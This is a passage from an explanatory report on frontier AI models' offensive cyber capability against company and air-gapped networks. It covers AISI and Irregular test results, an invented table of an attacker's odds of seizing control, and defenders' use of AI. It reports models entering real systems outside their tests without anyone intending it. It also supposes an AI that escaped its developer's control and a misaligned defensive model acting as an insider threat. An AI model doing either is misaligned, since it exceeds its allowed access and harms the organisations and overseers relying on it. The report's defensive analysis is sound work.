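The models did this without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that would be remarkable, because no model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

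Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as an enterprise network, the kind a large company runs. It was much better secured than most companies' networks, but it was not a hardened target, because it had no air gap or active defenders.

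Tests on real products show a similar jump. The security company Irregular has models attack software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", and a well-designed isolated system may be more like those than like the hard ones.

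The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems outside their security tests in the summer of 2026, without anyone intending it. Most used basic means, such as logins left exposed.

The next table reuses the invented two-officer example, but with the attacker starting outside, and shows why technical skill could make a bigger difference than persuasion.

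| Change | Chance of control |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 92,000 |
| A false instruction fools each officer 2% of the time instead of 1% | 1 in 43,000 |
| A program that reaches the isolated network always runs | 1 in 18,000 |
| The program can act without the officers' approval | 1 in 100 |
| It always runs and needs no approval | 1 in 20 |

Doubling the attacker's power to deceive the officers roughly doubles the chance of success, while making them unnecessary increases it more than 900 times. Whether an attacker can make them unnecessary depends on how the target divides authority. If a second signature is only a setting in a program, an attacker who controls the program can remove it. But software skill alone won't reveal a code stored outside the system, such as the one for the switch inside American warheads. The attacker still has to get that code from wherever people keep it.

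Even a very skilled AI attacker still needs people for some steps, because an AI without a body can't carry a file across an air gap or enter a code.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At $168 a run, an organisation could attack a copy of its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year.

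Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. This is probably partly because an attacker loses little when an automated attempt goes wrong, while a defender's automated mistake could shut down a working system. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that organisations fix the flaws AI reveals, then use AI to watch constantly for new attacks, and that they strengthen their defences within a few months if possible. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation.

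Isolated networks may get security fixes more slowly. Somebody has to carry each update across the air gap, and the owners of a weapon system will want to test it first. A flaw that a company fixes overnight could stay in an isolated system for months. Isolation gives defenders more time, but every extra update carried in is another chance for malware to get in.

AI may help against deception too. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had argued for a conspiracy theory. That is a good reason for cleared staff to discuss any strange approach with a colleague or security officer before acting on it. The researchers also found that telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading false beliefs, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such restrictions hinder people who misuse a commercial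 model, but offer little protection against an AI that has escaped its developer's control or learned to ignore them.

Using AI to defend a classified network also creates a risk. A model that searches the network for flaws needs wide access and will have details of each flaw before anyone has fixed it. If the model is misaligned, it is an insider threat with a current list of the agency's flaws.
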